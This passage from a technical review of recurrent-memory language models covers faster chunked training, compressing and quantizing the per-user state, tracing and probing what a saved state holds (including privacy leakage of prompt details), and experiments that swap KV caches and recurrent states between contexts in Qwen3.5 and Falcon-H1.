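Large chunks also make other designs practical, such as one by Cai and colleagues in which all layers write to a shared pool of memories. Compared with separate memories of the same total size, the shared pool raised the RULER average by 2.6 points at 124 million parameters and 2.1 points at 760 million, though the top score was still only 27.9%. Training was also up to 1.39 times as fast, because the writes of all layers merge into one operation.

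TNT combines large and small chunks. A global memory carries information through the whole text in chunks of 2,048 tokens. One or more local memories use small chunks and return to a trained starting state every few thousand tokens, so the GPU can process the segments between resets at the same time. A second, short stage of training then adapts the local memories to even smaller chunks.

The table shows how long 150-million-parameter models took to reach the same loss:

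| Model | Chunk size (local memory for TNT) | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Titans | 8 | 19.48 |
| Titans | 64 | 4.18 |
| TNT | 8 | 2.54 |
| TNT | 64 | 1.12 |
| Transformer with gating and optimized attention | none | 0.96 |

TNT's headline speedup of 17 times compares TNT at a chunk size of 64 with Titans at 8. When both use the same chunk size, TNT is 7.7 times as fast at 8 and 3.7 times as fast at 64. Its average perplexity is also better than that of Titans, at 24.10 with one local memory and 23.13 with four, but the gated transformer did better still, at 22.39. The second stage added about 5% more computation, and reducing the chunk size from 8 to 1 lowered perplexity only from 24.10 to 23.99. Using 8-token chunks therefore seems to worsen average prediction only a little once training has adapted the model to them.

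TNT also projects the query onto the directions of recent keys before reading a local memory, which bears on whether such memories retrieve by key. Removing this step raised perplexity on one dataset from 21.04 to 22.01. This supports the concern that queries often differ from the keys used for writing, and suggests that bringing them closer together helps.

ParaTTT, by contrast, is meant to recover token-by-token writing for deep memories. With a two-layer memory, it first computes the hidden vectors of all tokens as if the lower matrix never changed. Those vectors serve as keys for the upper matrix, which is an ordinary delta-rule memory with an exact parallel form. ParaTTT then passes the upper matrix's errors back through that matrix to estimate how each token should have changed the lower one. It recomputes the hidden vectors with those changes and repeats the process, handling the whole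 text in parallel each time.

Loo and colleagues normally use two refinements. On a randomly initialized memory and 4,096 tokens, these were as accurate as TTT-MLP's approximation with chunks of about five tokens and took 1/32 of the time. A full model with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times as fast as TTT-MLP, but about a third as fast as models with matrix memories. The table shows model quality at this size. SWDE tests whether a model can extract facts from web pages.

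| | Perplexity on WikiText | SWDE (%) | Needle average, 4K tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 26.57 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| TTT-MLP | 26.12 | 33.1 | 31.5 |
| ParaTTT | 25.46 | 41.9 | 32.6 |
| Transformer | 25.34 | 54.6 | 38.6 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, ParaTTT still beat Gated DeltaNet on SWDE, 62.8% to 59.0%, but had a lower needle average at 32,000 tokens, 14.7% against 17.5%. The models weren't matched for computation or state size, and each ParaTTT configuration was trained only once. Closer approximation didn't always help. Training the smaller model with five refinements raised its needle average at 4,000 tokens from 32.6% to 40.1%, but the average at 32,000 tokens fell from 16.0% to 5.8%.

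ParaTTT uses refinements only while reading a prompt. During generation it makes exact writes, one token at a time. The two procedures gave similar predictions on 512-token texts, but their predictions differed more on longer documents, and more refinements only partly reduced the difference. The same text can therefore produce a different memory depending on whether the user supplied it or the model generated it.

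### Moving the state during generation

During generation, the model has to update its memory one token at a time because the later tokens in a chunk don't exist yet. For a single user, the state is a small part of the data the GPU moves. A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each reads about 54 GB of weights per token, while reading and writing a 151 MB state moves 0.3 GB. With many users, the GPU can read the weights once for the whole group, but it has to read and write a separate state for each user, so at about 180 users it moves as much data for the states as for the weights.

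Storage can become a problem sooner, because serving software also reserves spare copies of each state. Yao and colleagues found that in SGLang, a widely used serving program, the states of Qwen3.8-27B take up more space than its weights when it handles 70 simultaneous requests. That is consistent with about five copies of the state per request.

Gupta and colleagues avoid the traffic by keeping one layer's state permanently on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. They estimated 63 microseconds per token, compared with a measured 285 on an H100. The H100 needs only about 2 microseconds to move that layer's state, so most of the 285 must come from the plain reference program they ran on it, and a faster program could erase the FPGA's advantage. The FPGA's 17.6 MB of internal memory also couldn't hold the full 50 MB state of the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

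### Storing the state in fewer bits

Rounding the numbers is a remedy that takes fewer resources. With 4 bits, each entry is rounded to one of 15 levels, which are the integers from $-7$ to $7$ multiplied by a step size shared by a group of entries. If the largest entry in the group is 70 in absolute value, the step size is 10 and every entry between $-5$ and $5$ becomes zero.

Rounding a memory state is riskier than rounding slow weights, because the model rounds the state again after every token and builds the next state on the result. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the new rounding error, the total error follows

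$$E_t=\alpha_tE_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})+\varepsilon_t .$$

Decay shrinks the old error, and the delta rule removes some of it in the direction of the current key. Errors last longest in heads with little decay and in directions that later keys rarely use. Across the 2,304 heads of Qwen3.8-27B, Yao and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.80 between how slowly a head forgets and how much error it accumulates. Careless rounding therefore does the most damage to the heads that keep facts from far back.

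STEPQuant gives more bits to heads (or, in Kimi Linear, key channels) where errors are large and last long, and keeps a few at 16 bits. It also sets separate scales for key channels and value channels, with finer steps for the key channels that most affect what the model reads. These are average scores on seven reasoning benchmarks that allowed up to 65,536 generated tokens:

| State | Bits per number (Qwen, Kimi) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) | Kimi Linear, 48B (%) |
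|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | 32 | 80.6 | 61.5 |
| Uniform rounding | 8 | 71.9 | 56.0 |
| Uniform rounding | 6 | 45.0 | 45.7 |
| Uniform rounding | 4 | 12.7 | 21.6 |
| STEPQuant | 6.4, 6.3 | 80.6 | 61.5 |
| STEPQuant | 4.6, 4.3 | 80.5 | 58.5 |

On tasks with short answers, uniform 8-bit rounding lowered Qwen's score by only 1.5 points, compared with 8.7 here, as one would expect if errors build up during generation. The 4-bit version of STEPQuant isn't safe for every model: it lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average from 70.2% to 54.1%, while the 6-bit version caused no loss. For 512 requests to Qwen3.8-27B with compressed weights, the 6-bit version cut reserved memory from 420 to 131 GiB and made the state updates 2.9 times as fast.

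PACE rounds less often. It keeps the latest keys, values and gates in a small buffer and updates the stored matrix once every eight tokens. For a head with a constant decay gate $\alpha$, the error energy (its squared size) that builds up when rounding every $P$ tokens is at most

$$\frac{e}{1-\alpha^{2P}},$$

where $e$ is the energy added by one rounding. At $\alpha=0.999$, this is about $500e$ when rounding every token and $63e$ when rounding every eight.

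Haller and colleagues tested this change separately with simple 4-bit rounding. On three benchmarks, the average for Qwen3.5-4B rose from 76.7% to 84.1%, compared with 88.7% without rounding. The full method also groups entries by value channel, because some channels stay large over many tokens, and it keeps a quarter of the heads at 8 bits. It uses 6.8 bits per number, including the buffer. With it, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 87.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 87.5% without rounding. These tests capped mathematics answers at 1,024 tokens, so they are weaker evidence than the STEPQuant tests about errors that grow over a long generation.

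Accuracy can depend heavily on which part of the buffer is stored at low precision. Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on a test of tracking variables through 32,000 tokens when the buffer's keys were stored at 4 bits and its values at 16, but only 1.7% when the precisions were reversed. Haller and colleagues explain that the program rescales each key to length 1 after rounding, which removes part of the key's error, while an error in a value goes into the memory unchanged. Anyone inspecting the memory also needs the buffer, because the stored matrix can be several tokens out of date.

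### Storing fewer dimensions

SPARE reduces the number of entries rather than their precision. In many heads, a few directions account for most of the matrix. SPARE uses sample text to find the main directions of each head's keys, then stores only the part of the memory along them. This might reduce a 256 by 256 matrix to 256 by 32. The directions stay fixed during inference, and the model reads and writes the smaller matrix without rebuilding the original.

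In the two-key example, if the memory keeps only the first direction, the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ become 1 and 0.6. They now differ only in length, so one number can't store two unrelated values under them. Shortening the second key also weakens its write, which corrects only $0.6^2=36\%$ of the error at a write strength of 1. SPARE compensates by strengthening the write. In the 24-layer model, this compensation improved accuracy on a retrieval test by 7.6 points with the smaller memory in the table below and by 11.1 points with the larger.

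| State per user | Perplexity on WikiText | Four-choice retrieval (%) | Generation speed, 512 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 MiB, original | 9.9 | 70.5 | 1 |
| 12 MiB | 12.6 | 60.4 | 1.78 times |
| 6 MiB | 16.7 | 56.8 | 2.55 times |

Heads differ greatly in how many directions they need. Giving every head the same number in the 6 MiB version lowered retrieval accuracy from 56.8% to 33.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Even with the better allocation, Wan and colleagues' method loses far more quality at a fourfold reduction than STEPQuant does at a fivefold one. Their model has no attention layers to make up for missing information, and they didn't retrain it, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better in general.

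## Tracing and decoding the contents of a stored state

A saved memory state is a large block of unlabeled numbers. If the memory is a matrix and someone kept a log of the writes, an inspector can calculate exactly how much each past token contributes to a read. Without a log, the inspector has to decode the numbers by reading the memory with a likely key or by training a probe. Most of the published evidence on decoding dates from 2026 and comes from small open models.

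### Splitting a read by past token

The Gated DeltaNet update becomes easier to trace once the terms that contain the old memory are collected:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}A_t+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top},\qquad A_t=\alpha_t\,(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top}).$$

The matrix $A_t$ combines the decay and the correction that token $t$ applies to everything already stored, and the other term is the new content. If the memory starts empty, applying this formula token by token gives

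$$W_T=\sum_{i}\beta_iv_ik_i^{\top}A_{i+1}A_{i+2}\cdots A_T .$$

Each write therefore passes through the decays and corrections of all later tokens. When the layer reads with a query $q$, everything after $v_i$ multiplies out to a single number:

$$W_Tq=\sum_i a_iv_i,\qquad a_i=\beta_ik_i^{\top}A_{i+1}\cdots A_T\,q .$$

The read is a weighted sum of the original values, as in attention, but the weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one.

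In the two-key example without decay, where the memory stores 10 at $(1,0)$ and then 5 at $(0.6,0.8)$, the second token's matrix is

$$A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns the first write from $(10,0)$ into $(6.4,-4.8)$. The second write is $(3,4)$, and the two add up to the final memory, $(9.4,-0.8)$. Any read splits in the same way:

| Query | From the first write | From the second write | Result |
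|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 6.4 | 3 | 9.4 |
| $(0.6,0.8)$ | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $(0,1)$ | −4.8 | 4 | −0.8 |

The 0 in the second row comes from the delta rule's correction.

Haller and colleagues divide the memory differently, writing each update as the key times the correction that the layer adds. In the example, the corrections are 10 and −1, so the parts are $(10,0)$ and $(-0.6,-0.8)$, and a read at the first key gets 10 from the first token and −0.6 from the second. The total is still 9.4, but what the second token removed is now attributed to that token.

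Which split is more useful depends on the question. Leaving out the first token, with everything else unchanged, lowers the read at the first key by 6.4, which matches the first split. Leaving out the second token raises that read from 9.4 to 10, so it contributed −0.6, which matches the second split. These two effects add up to 5.8 instead of 9.4, so no split that accounts for the whole read can include both.

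### What the split requires

The weight $a_i$ depends on the keys and gates of every later token, and the final matrix doesn't store those keys and gates. Many different histories could have produced the two-key memory, and the same is true of larger matrices. A 128 by 128 matrix has 16,384 entries, while each token supplies a key, a value and two gates, or 258 numbers. After 64 tokens, the history contains more numbers than the matrix.

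*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) measured how much later text alters a stored record in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter hybrid model with 20 KDA layers. The experiment placed two different texts of equal length after the same record and compared the record's contribution to the final matrices. With purely additive writes, the contribution was the same after both texts. Adding decay made the contributions differ by up to 10.9%, and a log of the decay factors was enough to correct for this. With the full delta rule, they differed by 12 to 49%, and correcting for decay still left a difference of 8 to 49%. The decay correction falls short because, as the two-key example shows, shrinking cannot turn $(10,0)$ into $(6.4,-4.8)$.

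Ramesh's log of keys and gates needed 481 KiB per token, so logging 88 tokens took as much space as a full copy of the model's recurrent and convolution state. Splitting a read also requires the values, which this log leaves out.

For a deep memory, the split generally fails even with a complete log. The derivation assumes that each token multiplies the old memory by a matrix that doesn't depend on the memory's contents, but the gradient in a deep memory depends nonlinearly on the current weights. The output of a read also isn't generally a sum of contributions from individual writes. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies its input by a weight and returns the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The weight starts at −1, and each of two writes adds 1 to it. For an input of 1, the unit returns 1 after both writes but would return 0 with either write alone, so any division of the 1 between them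 is arbitrary. The split works again if the model writes only to the memory's last matrix and doesn't normalize the result, because the memory is then a matrix memory with transformed keys.

### Influence beyond a token's own write

The split also keeps the later keys, values and gates as recorded, although the higher layers would have written different things if the model had never read the token.

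Ramesh compared a record's calculated contribution with its effect on the matrices in both cases. When the comparison reused the recorded inputs, the two matched to within about six parts in a million. They matched much less closely when the comparison used a model that had never read the record. Immediately after the record, the states with and without it differed by 30.8% of the state's size (the median over layers and test cases). After another 4,096 tokens, they still differed by 4.5%, and subtracting the record's calculated contribution reduced this only to 4.4%. By then, nearly all of the remaining difference came from how the record had changed the processing of later text.

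*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes these indirect effects and follows them to the model's response. The method runs the model on the original text and again with the tokens of interest replaced by an end-of-text token, while keeping the response fixed. The difference in the response's log probability is the total effect to explain. The method then works backwards through the model and divides this difference among the input tokens.

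Several quantities can change together, which makes it difficult to determine how much each contributes to the difference. Suppose the decay gate is 0.5 and a memory entry is 4 in the run with replaced tokens, while the gate is 1 and the entry is 10 in the original run. Their product rises from 2 to 10. The method multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity, so it attributes $6\times0.75=4.5$ to the memory entry and $0.5\times7=3.5$ to the gate, which add up to the full difference of 8. For Gated DeltaNet, the same result comes from taking the changes in one order, then in the reverse order, and averaging the two. The calculation covers keys, values, queries and both gates.

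Liang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-9B against FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method. Each method could select 10% of the input tokens in the needle tests and 30% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts.

| Evidence found (%) | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Two values under one key | 60.5 | 83.5 |
| Eight values under one key | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| Eight separate keys | 10.7 | 14.6 |
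| HotpotQA, all supporting facts | 58.3 | 95.8 |

Another test removed the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how quickly the response became less likely. By this measure, DeltaTrace was better on 9 of 13 tasks, but slightly worse on all three that required several keys. The results cover the whole hybrid model, so they don't show how much of each token's influence passed through the memory matrices and how much through attention. The method also needs two complete runs, so it can't be used to explain a saved state whose text is no longer available.

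### Reading with a known key

An inspector who knows a key can query the memory with its ordinary read operation. *Muir* (2026) does this in a synthetic test that reads the memory with an earlier token's key and measures how far the result is from the value stored for that token. In the two-key example, the first key returns 9.4 instead of 10, an error of 0.6.

This is harder in a language model. The key for "car" depends on the surrounding text and on the short convolution, so the inspector needs either the recorded key or one from a similar sentence. The result is also a vector in the head's own coordinates rather than a word, and one way to interpret it is to compare it with the values that the same layer computes for candidate words.

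A simpler method is to ask the model about a suspected fact and look at the probabilities instead of the answer. Ramesh tried this on 40 synthetic contexts after hiding the attention entries of a target record but leaving the recurrent state unchanged. The model no longer gave the exact answer in any of them. But someone who already knew the candidate value could check the probability the model assigned to it, averaged over three questions. This score separated contexts that had contained the record from those that hadn't with an AUC of 0.740, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A threshold set in advance detected 12 of the 40 records and raised a false alarm in 3 of 40 contexts without the record.

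Subtracting the record's calculated contribution from the matrices as well lowered the AUC to 0.519. This effect is large, yet the same correction barely changed the size of the difference between states after long texts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the AUC was measured on contexts with only 128 or 1,024 later tokens. Still, they suggest that the size of a difference between two states is a poor guide to how much information someone can recover from it.

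### Training a probe on private information

A probe needs only saved states from texts with known labels, not the keys or a log of the writes. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes to test what someone with access to a small part of the state could learn about a private prompt. The two hybrid models they tested were Granite-4.0-H-350M, which has Mamba-type memory layers, and Qwen3.5-2B, which uses Gated DeltaNet.

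The prompts described invented people, and each contained a private condition and rules for how the model should respond to certain commands. The Qwen prompts also contained a secret "vault" word. The probe was a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, and it chose among four possible answers for each item. It used 8,192 numbers from the state, less than 0.2% of the total. In these tests, Fu and colleagues also reduced each number to an 8-bit code and gave the probe only the count of ones in that code. They tested the probe on people and prompt wording that were not in its training data.

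These are the results for Qwen3.5-2B, with 128 test people in each of two runs:

| Item | First run (%) | Second run (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 83.6 | 89.1 | 25 |
| Vault word | 43.0 | 33.6 | 25 |
| Response rule for PING | 50.0 | 47.7 | 25 |
| Response rule for STATUS | 43.0 | 43.8 | 25 |
| Response rule for VERIFY | 35.2 | 40.6 | 25 |
| Condition and vault word together | 36.7 | 29.7 | 6.25 |

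The condition is much easier to recover than the vault word or the rules. Even for the condition, the probe only picks one of four known options, which is much easier than reconstructing an unknown prompt.

In two runs on Granite, the probe identified the condition for 68.8% and 82.8% of the test records, and the response rule for all of them. The perfect score may be partly due to when Fu and colleagues saved Granite's state. They saved it after the model had read the command but before it answered, so the state could already reflect the coming response. They saved Qwen's state before any command or question about the private facts.

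In the Granite tests, 32 numbers selected using the training data were enough to identify the condition 75% of the time. In the first run, these 32 came from 14 layers, while most of the numbers selected for the response rule came from the last two recurrent layers. An inspector who examined only a few layers could therefore find one item and miss another.

The private information remained detectable in Qwen's state after up to 24 turns of unrelated conversation, in histories of about 950 tokens. Fu and colleagues trained a probe on the state at the start and applied it unchanged to later states. At the end, it still identified the condition for 42.2% of people and the response rule for 45.3%. In matched conversations with the same public text but a different private condition and no original rules, its predictions agreed with the original labels 21.1% and 25.8% of the time, which is about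 chance. Accuracy for the condition fell after the first few turns, which may be partly because the state began to represent the condition differently, a change that a retrained probe could have detected.

In a test on comments by 300 synthetic authors, a probe on Qwen's state estimated each author's age with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for guessing the median age of the training authors. For sex, relationship status and education, the probe also did better than guessing the most common answer. The models received the comments without these labels, so a state can reveal personal attributes that nobody explicitly wrote down.

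### How much of the matrix a model uses

Probes can work on such a small sample partly because the entries of a memory matrix are far from independent. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, measured this with the effective rank. Any matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$. The effective rank is

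$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The effective rank of a matrix equals the number of directions if the matrix stretches all of them equally, and it approaches 1 if one direction dominates. In a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, the effective rank of the heads averaged about 7, or 5.3% of the maximum of 128. Individual heads ranged from about 1% to 16% of the maximum.

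A memory with a low effective rank can still hold many facts. In the parking example, the matrix that stores the car's slot and the bike's slot has two singular values of 1, so its effective rank is 2. If the car's stored value were ten times as long, the effective rank would be only 1.01, but both keys would still return their stored values.

However, uneven memories are more sensitive to errors in the query. Nazari and Rusch prove that for a full-rank matrix that uses a share $u$ of the maximum effective rank, the worst-case relative error in the output is at least $1/\sqrt u$ times the relative error in the query. This factor is about 4.3 for an average head in the DeltaNet model. Such amplification could affect an inspector who uses an approximate key to look for a weakly stored fact.

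Nazari and Rusch also removed half of the key channels from trained models and then briefly fine-tuned them. For a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard short tasks fell only from 59.4% to 58.0%. Tests that require recalling details show a larger loss:

| Score (%) | Gated DeltaNet 1.3B, full | Half the channels | Qwen3.5-9B, full | Half the channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
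| RULER, 4K tokens | 38.8 | 27.5 | 93.9 | 93.6 |
| Single needle, 4K tokens | 81.3 | 61.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Facts from web pages (SWDE) | 51.2 | 37.0 | 92.7 | 92.3 |

The removed channels made little difference to ordinary prediction, but the model without attention needed them to find specific facts. An inspector who looked only at the strongest directions of such a memory could miss those facts. Qwen3.5-9B lost almost nothing, probably because its attention layers can look the facts up directly.

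### Methods carried over from transformers

Researchers have also applied established transformer methods to models with a recurrent state, but these methods don't necessarily examine the state itself. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) studies how Mamba recalls facts from training, such as which city a landmark is in. It intervenes on internal components at different layers and tokens and measures the effect on the answer. Components in the middle layers matter most at the last token of the subject's name, and those in later layers at the end of the prompt, much as in transformers.

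The paper also inserts new facts with rank-one editing, which adds an outer product to a trained weight matrix. A write to a matrix memory also adds an outer product, but the edit changes slow weights, so it persists after a reset and affects every conversation. These experiments show where the model retrieves trained knowledge, but not which facts from the current text are in its memory state.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) intervened closer to the memory. They recorded the activations of Mamba-130M's recurrent block, chose those that varied most across texts, and checked whether removing them hurt next-token prediction. They then multiplied the chosen activations by 2 or 5 during inference. This improved the scores of seven models on six benchmarks by 8.27% on average, with settings chosen in the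 same way for each model.

The selection included 668 of Mamba's 768 candidate subspaces, too many to be a narrow bottleneck. Disturbing them raised perplexity on factual prompts by 46% to 475%, depending on the type of fact, but this affected so much of the layer that the result doesn't show where any particular fact is stored. The method also changes activations as they pass through the model instead of editing a saved state. Later layers receive different inputs and may write different things to their own memories, but the study doesn't decode those memories.

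### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a successful probe may pick up information that the model never uses. If a head in the two-key example only reads with queries along $(1,0)$, a probe could learn something from the second entry, −0.8, although no read depends on it. Similarly, the experimenters in the age experiment supplied labels to train the probe to estimate age, but the model itself may never have done anything equivalent.

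A failed probe is equally weak evidence that information is absent. In a third Qwen test, Fu and colleagues chose which part of the state to observe before looking at two of the response rules. The probe identified those rules for 47 and 45 of 128 people, while the model followed them for 123 and 124. The model may have relied on parts of the state that the probe didn't cover, or on the KV cache of its attention layers.

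Ramesh tested one synthetic record in Kimi Linear by setting all the recurrent matrices to zero while leaving the attention cache and convolution state in place. The first token of the correct answer was still the most likely, with a probability of 0.881. The model could therefore answer this question without those matrices, regardless of what a probe might have found in them.

Fu and colleagues tested directly whether the model uses its memory. When they copied all the recurrent matrices from one conversation into another with a different response rule, the model's scores moved towards the first conversation's rule in all 384 pairs. This shows that the matrices affect the answer, but not that the model uses the same numbers that the probe reads. To test that, an experimenter would have to change the state only along the probe's direction and check whether the answer changes.

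## Swapping memories between contexts in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1

The swap by Fu and colleagues shows that the recurrent matrices affect a hybrid model's answer, but not how their contribution differs from that of the KV cache. To compare the two, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, removed either the cache or the recurrent state, then combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In most of their models, exact facts in the answer came from the cache, while its language and persona depended mainly on the recurrent state.

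The main models were Qwen3.5-4B, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs attention and a Mamba layer in parallel in every block. "Recurrent state" here means all the fixed-size data that the model carries forward, including the recent inputs to the short convolutions.

### Keeping only one kind of memory

Prefill is the step in which a model processes its prompt before generating anything. Split-prefill divides the prompt into a context and a question. The model processes the context once, and the experimenters save the resulting KV cache and recurrent state. They then give the model the same question with both saved parts, with the cache alone, and with the recurrent state alone. The model processes the question normally each time, so any difference between the answers comes from which saved parts it was given.

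Afendulev and colleagues used four small tasks. In the dictionary task, the model is given 15 to 30 entries and must return the value under one key. In the list task, it must return the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10. In the language task, the context contains an instruction to answer only in one of 18 languages, and the question is in English. In the persona task, the context describes a character such as a pirate or a wizard, the question is neutral, and another language model judges whether the answer is in character.

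| Score (%) | Qwen3.5-4B, both | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B, both | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary value | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| List item | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Requested language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

The models keep 64 to 98% of their accuracy on the two retrieval tasks with the cache alone, but answer none of the questions correctly with the state alone. Shorter dictionaries and lists gave the same result, so the state's limited capacity doesn't explain the failure. On the language task, the state alone is enough for 70 to 80% of answers and the cache alone for about 1%, although the cache contains the instruction. The persona results are similar but less clear, since Falcon-H1-3B loses more than half its score with the state alone.

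Anyone repeating this experiment has to check that the software uses the saved state. Many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only if the next input is a single token. If the experimenter feeds in the whole question at once, the layer starts again from zero without reporting an error, so the saved state appears to contain nothing. Afendulev and colleagues found one model in which restoring the state did not change the output scores at all. When they fed in the question token by token instead, the largest change was 12.1.

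### Combining two contexts

Removing one kind of memory puts the model in a condition that did not occur in training, because it normally updates both kinds at every token. When only the state is kept, the question also starts at position 0, as if nothing had come before it. Some of the failures could therefore come from this mismatch with training rather than from missing information.

State-swap replaces the model's recurrent state with one from another context instead of emptying it. Suppose context A contains a dictionary and an instruction to answer in French, and context B contains the same keys with different values and an instruction to answer in German. The model reads each context separately. The experimenters then combine the cache from A with the recurrent state from B and ask for the value under one key. The model gives A's value in a German sentence.

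The swap column below shows how often both the value and the language came from the expected context. It gives both results where the two directions of the swap differ. The other columns come from split-prefill.

| Percent | Swap | Language, state only | Language, cache only | Persona, state only | Persona, cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 70 | 1 | 49 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 62 | 1 | 63 | 8 |
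| Qwen3.5-27B | 96, 95 | 83 | 8 | 66 | 31 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 99 | 79 | 1 | 28 | 6 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 89, 87 | 61 | 5 | 25 | 29 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72, 71 | 41 | 25 | 18 | 33 |

In the two main models, at least 99% of the answers combined the value from one context with the language from the other. In every model, the value came from the context that supplied the cache, so all the failures in the larger models were in the language. The division between cache and state is much weaker in the larger Falcon models, where the cache alone conveys a persona better than the state alone. Afendulev and colleagues ran the 27- and 34-billion-parameter models only once, but the 7-billion-parameter Falcon already shows the weaker division over three runs. Three hybrids from other families (Kimi-Linear, Olmo-Hybrid and Jamba2) behaved more like Qwen3.5, and 90 to 100% of their swaps gave the expected result.

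The swap only partly removes the concern about unusual conditions. Both memories come from complete contexts, but training never included such a combination. Because the cache always contains a competing value for the requested key, the swap shows which source determines the answer when they conflict, but not whether the state contains the other value. The experimenters didn't swap personas, so the evidence for persona comes only from split-prefill.

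### Naming a language without using it

Afendulev and colleagues also told models to answer only in a given language and then asked which language that was. With the cache alone, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name (such as "Russian") 90% of the time and its native name 5% of the time. With the recurrent state alone, it gave the English name 10% of the time and the native name 95% of the time. The model can therefore report the instruction using the cache alone, but it needs the recurrent state to follow it.

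The state-only result is arguably also a kind of recall, since the model names the right language. A model already about to answer in Russian may only have to name the language it is using, which is easier than looking up an arbitrary value. But that doesn't explain Falcon-H1-34B, which gave the language's correct English name 65% of the time with the state alone. In that model, the state carries the instruction in a form the model can report. The smallest Falcon is a different kind of exception. With the state alone, it named the language in that language only 10% of the time, although it followed the language instruction 79% of the time in the larger test.

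### False recognition

If the recurrent state can't supply a dictionary value, it may still record roughly what the text was about. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with a method from psychology. The context lists words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and the question is whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list. It wasn't, but people often remember it. These are the shares of "yes" answers with the state alone:

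| Answered "yes" (%) | Word in the list | Related word, not in the list | Unrelated word, not in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 98 | 87 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93 | 89 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 29 | 1 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 72 | 45 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99 | 99 | 18 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100 | 72 | 0 |

The low figures in the last column show that most of these models don't simply say "yes" to everything. They respond to the list's topic but often fail to distinguish listed words from other words on that topic. With both kinds of memory, no model accepted an absent word in this test. With the cache alone, Qwen3.5-4B also rejected every absent word, but it missed 29% of the words in the list. Falcon-H1-7B's results are hard to interpret because, with the cache alone, it accepted over half of both the related and the unrelated absent words.

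Overlapping keys could produce this error, although nobody has tested whether they do. Suppose a memory stores the value 1, for "seen", for each of nine words, using keys of length 1 that are at right angles to one another. If the key for "sleep", which was not in the list, has a dot product of 0.3 with each of these keys, a read for "sleep" returns 2.7, while a read for a listed word returns 1. A model that used the size of the read to measure familiarity would therefore score "sleep" higher than a listed word such as "bed".

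In a second test, the list contains two words whose parts can be recombined to form the word in the question, such as "sunflower" and "moonlight" for "sunlight". With the state alone, Qwen3.5-4B answered "yes" 32% of the time, compared with 18% when the list contained only the word sharing the first part, 5% when it contained only the word sharing the second, and 10% for unrelated words. The same account would fit these results. For example, if the key for "sunlight" has a dot product of 0.6 with each of the two stored keys, either one alone gives a read of 0.6, and both together give 1.2.

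This second effect is smaller and less consistent. Falcon-H1-3B accepted 15% of the recombined words and 4 to 6% of the words with only one part in the list. Qwen3.5-27B gave false answers about as often for words with one part in the list as for words with two (50 to 52%), and Falcon-H1-7B accepted 68% of unrelated words and 75% of recombined ones. The paper's main text describes the rate for words with one part in the list as near the minimum, which fits Falcon-H1-3B but not Qwen3.5-4B, where the rate was 18%.

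### What a score of zero means

A score of zero with the state alone shows that the model can't produce the requested value from the state, but the value, or some trace of it, may still be there. Ramesh's test on Kimi Linear and the probes on Qwen3.5-2B both found such traces. Afendulev and colleagues likewise limit their claim to the effects of each kind of memory, not its contents, and leave probing to later work.

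Afendulev and colleagues note that recurrent models on their own keep at least partial recall on similar tasks, so the zero recall is not a general property of fixed-size memories either. The results for Larson's DeltaNet variant and for Gated DeltaNet without attention fit this.

The division may come from outer training. If attention can already look up a value exactly, also writing it to the recurrent state hardly lowers the loss, so the slow weights may never learn to retrieve it from there. Testing this would require training the same recurrent layers with and without attention. Until someone does, the result shouldn't be extended to models without attention layers, such as TTT-Linear.

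### Removing whole layers

An earlier experiment removed entire components instead of their saved contents. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, switched off all the attention or all the recurrent layers in two small models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2:

| Perplexity | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Falcon-H1-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
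| Complete model | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Without attention | 625 | 17.7 |
| Without recurrent layers | 268,337 | 295 |

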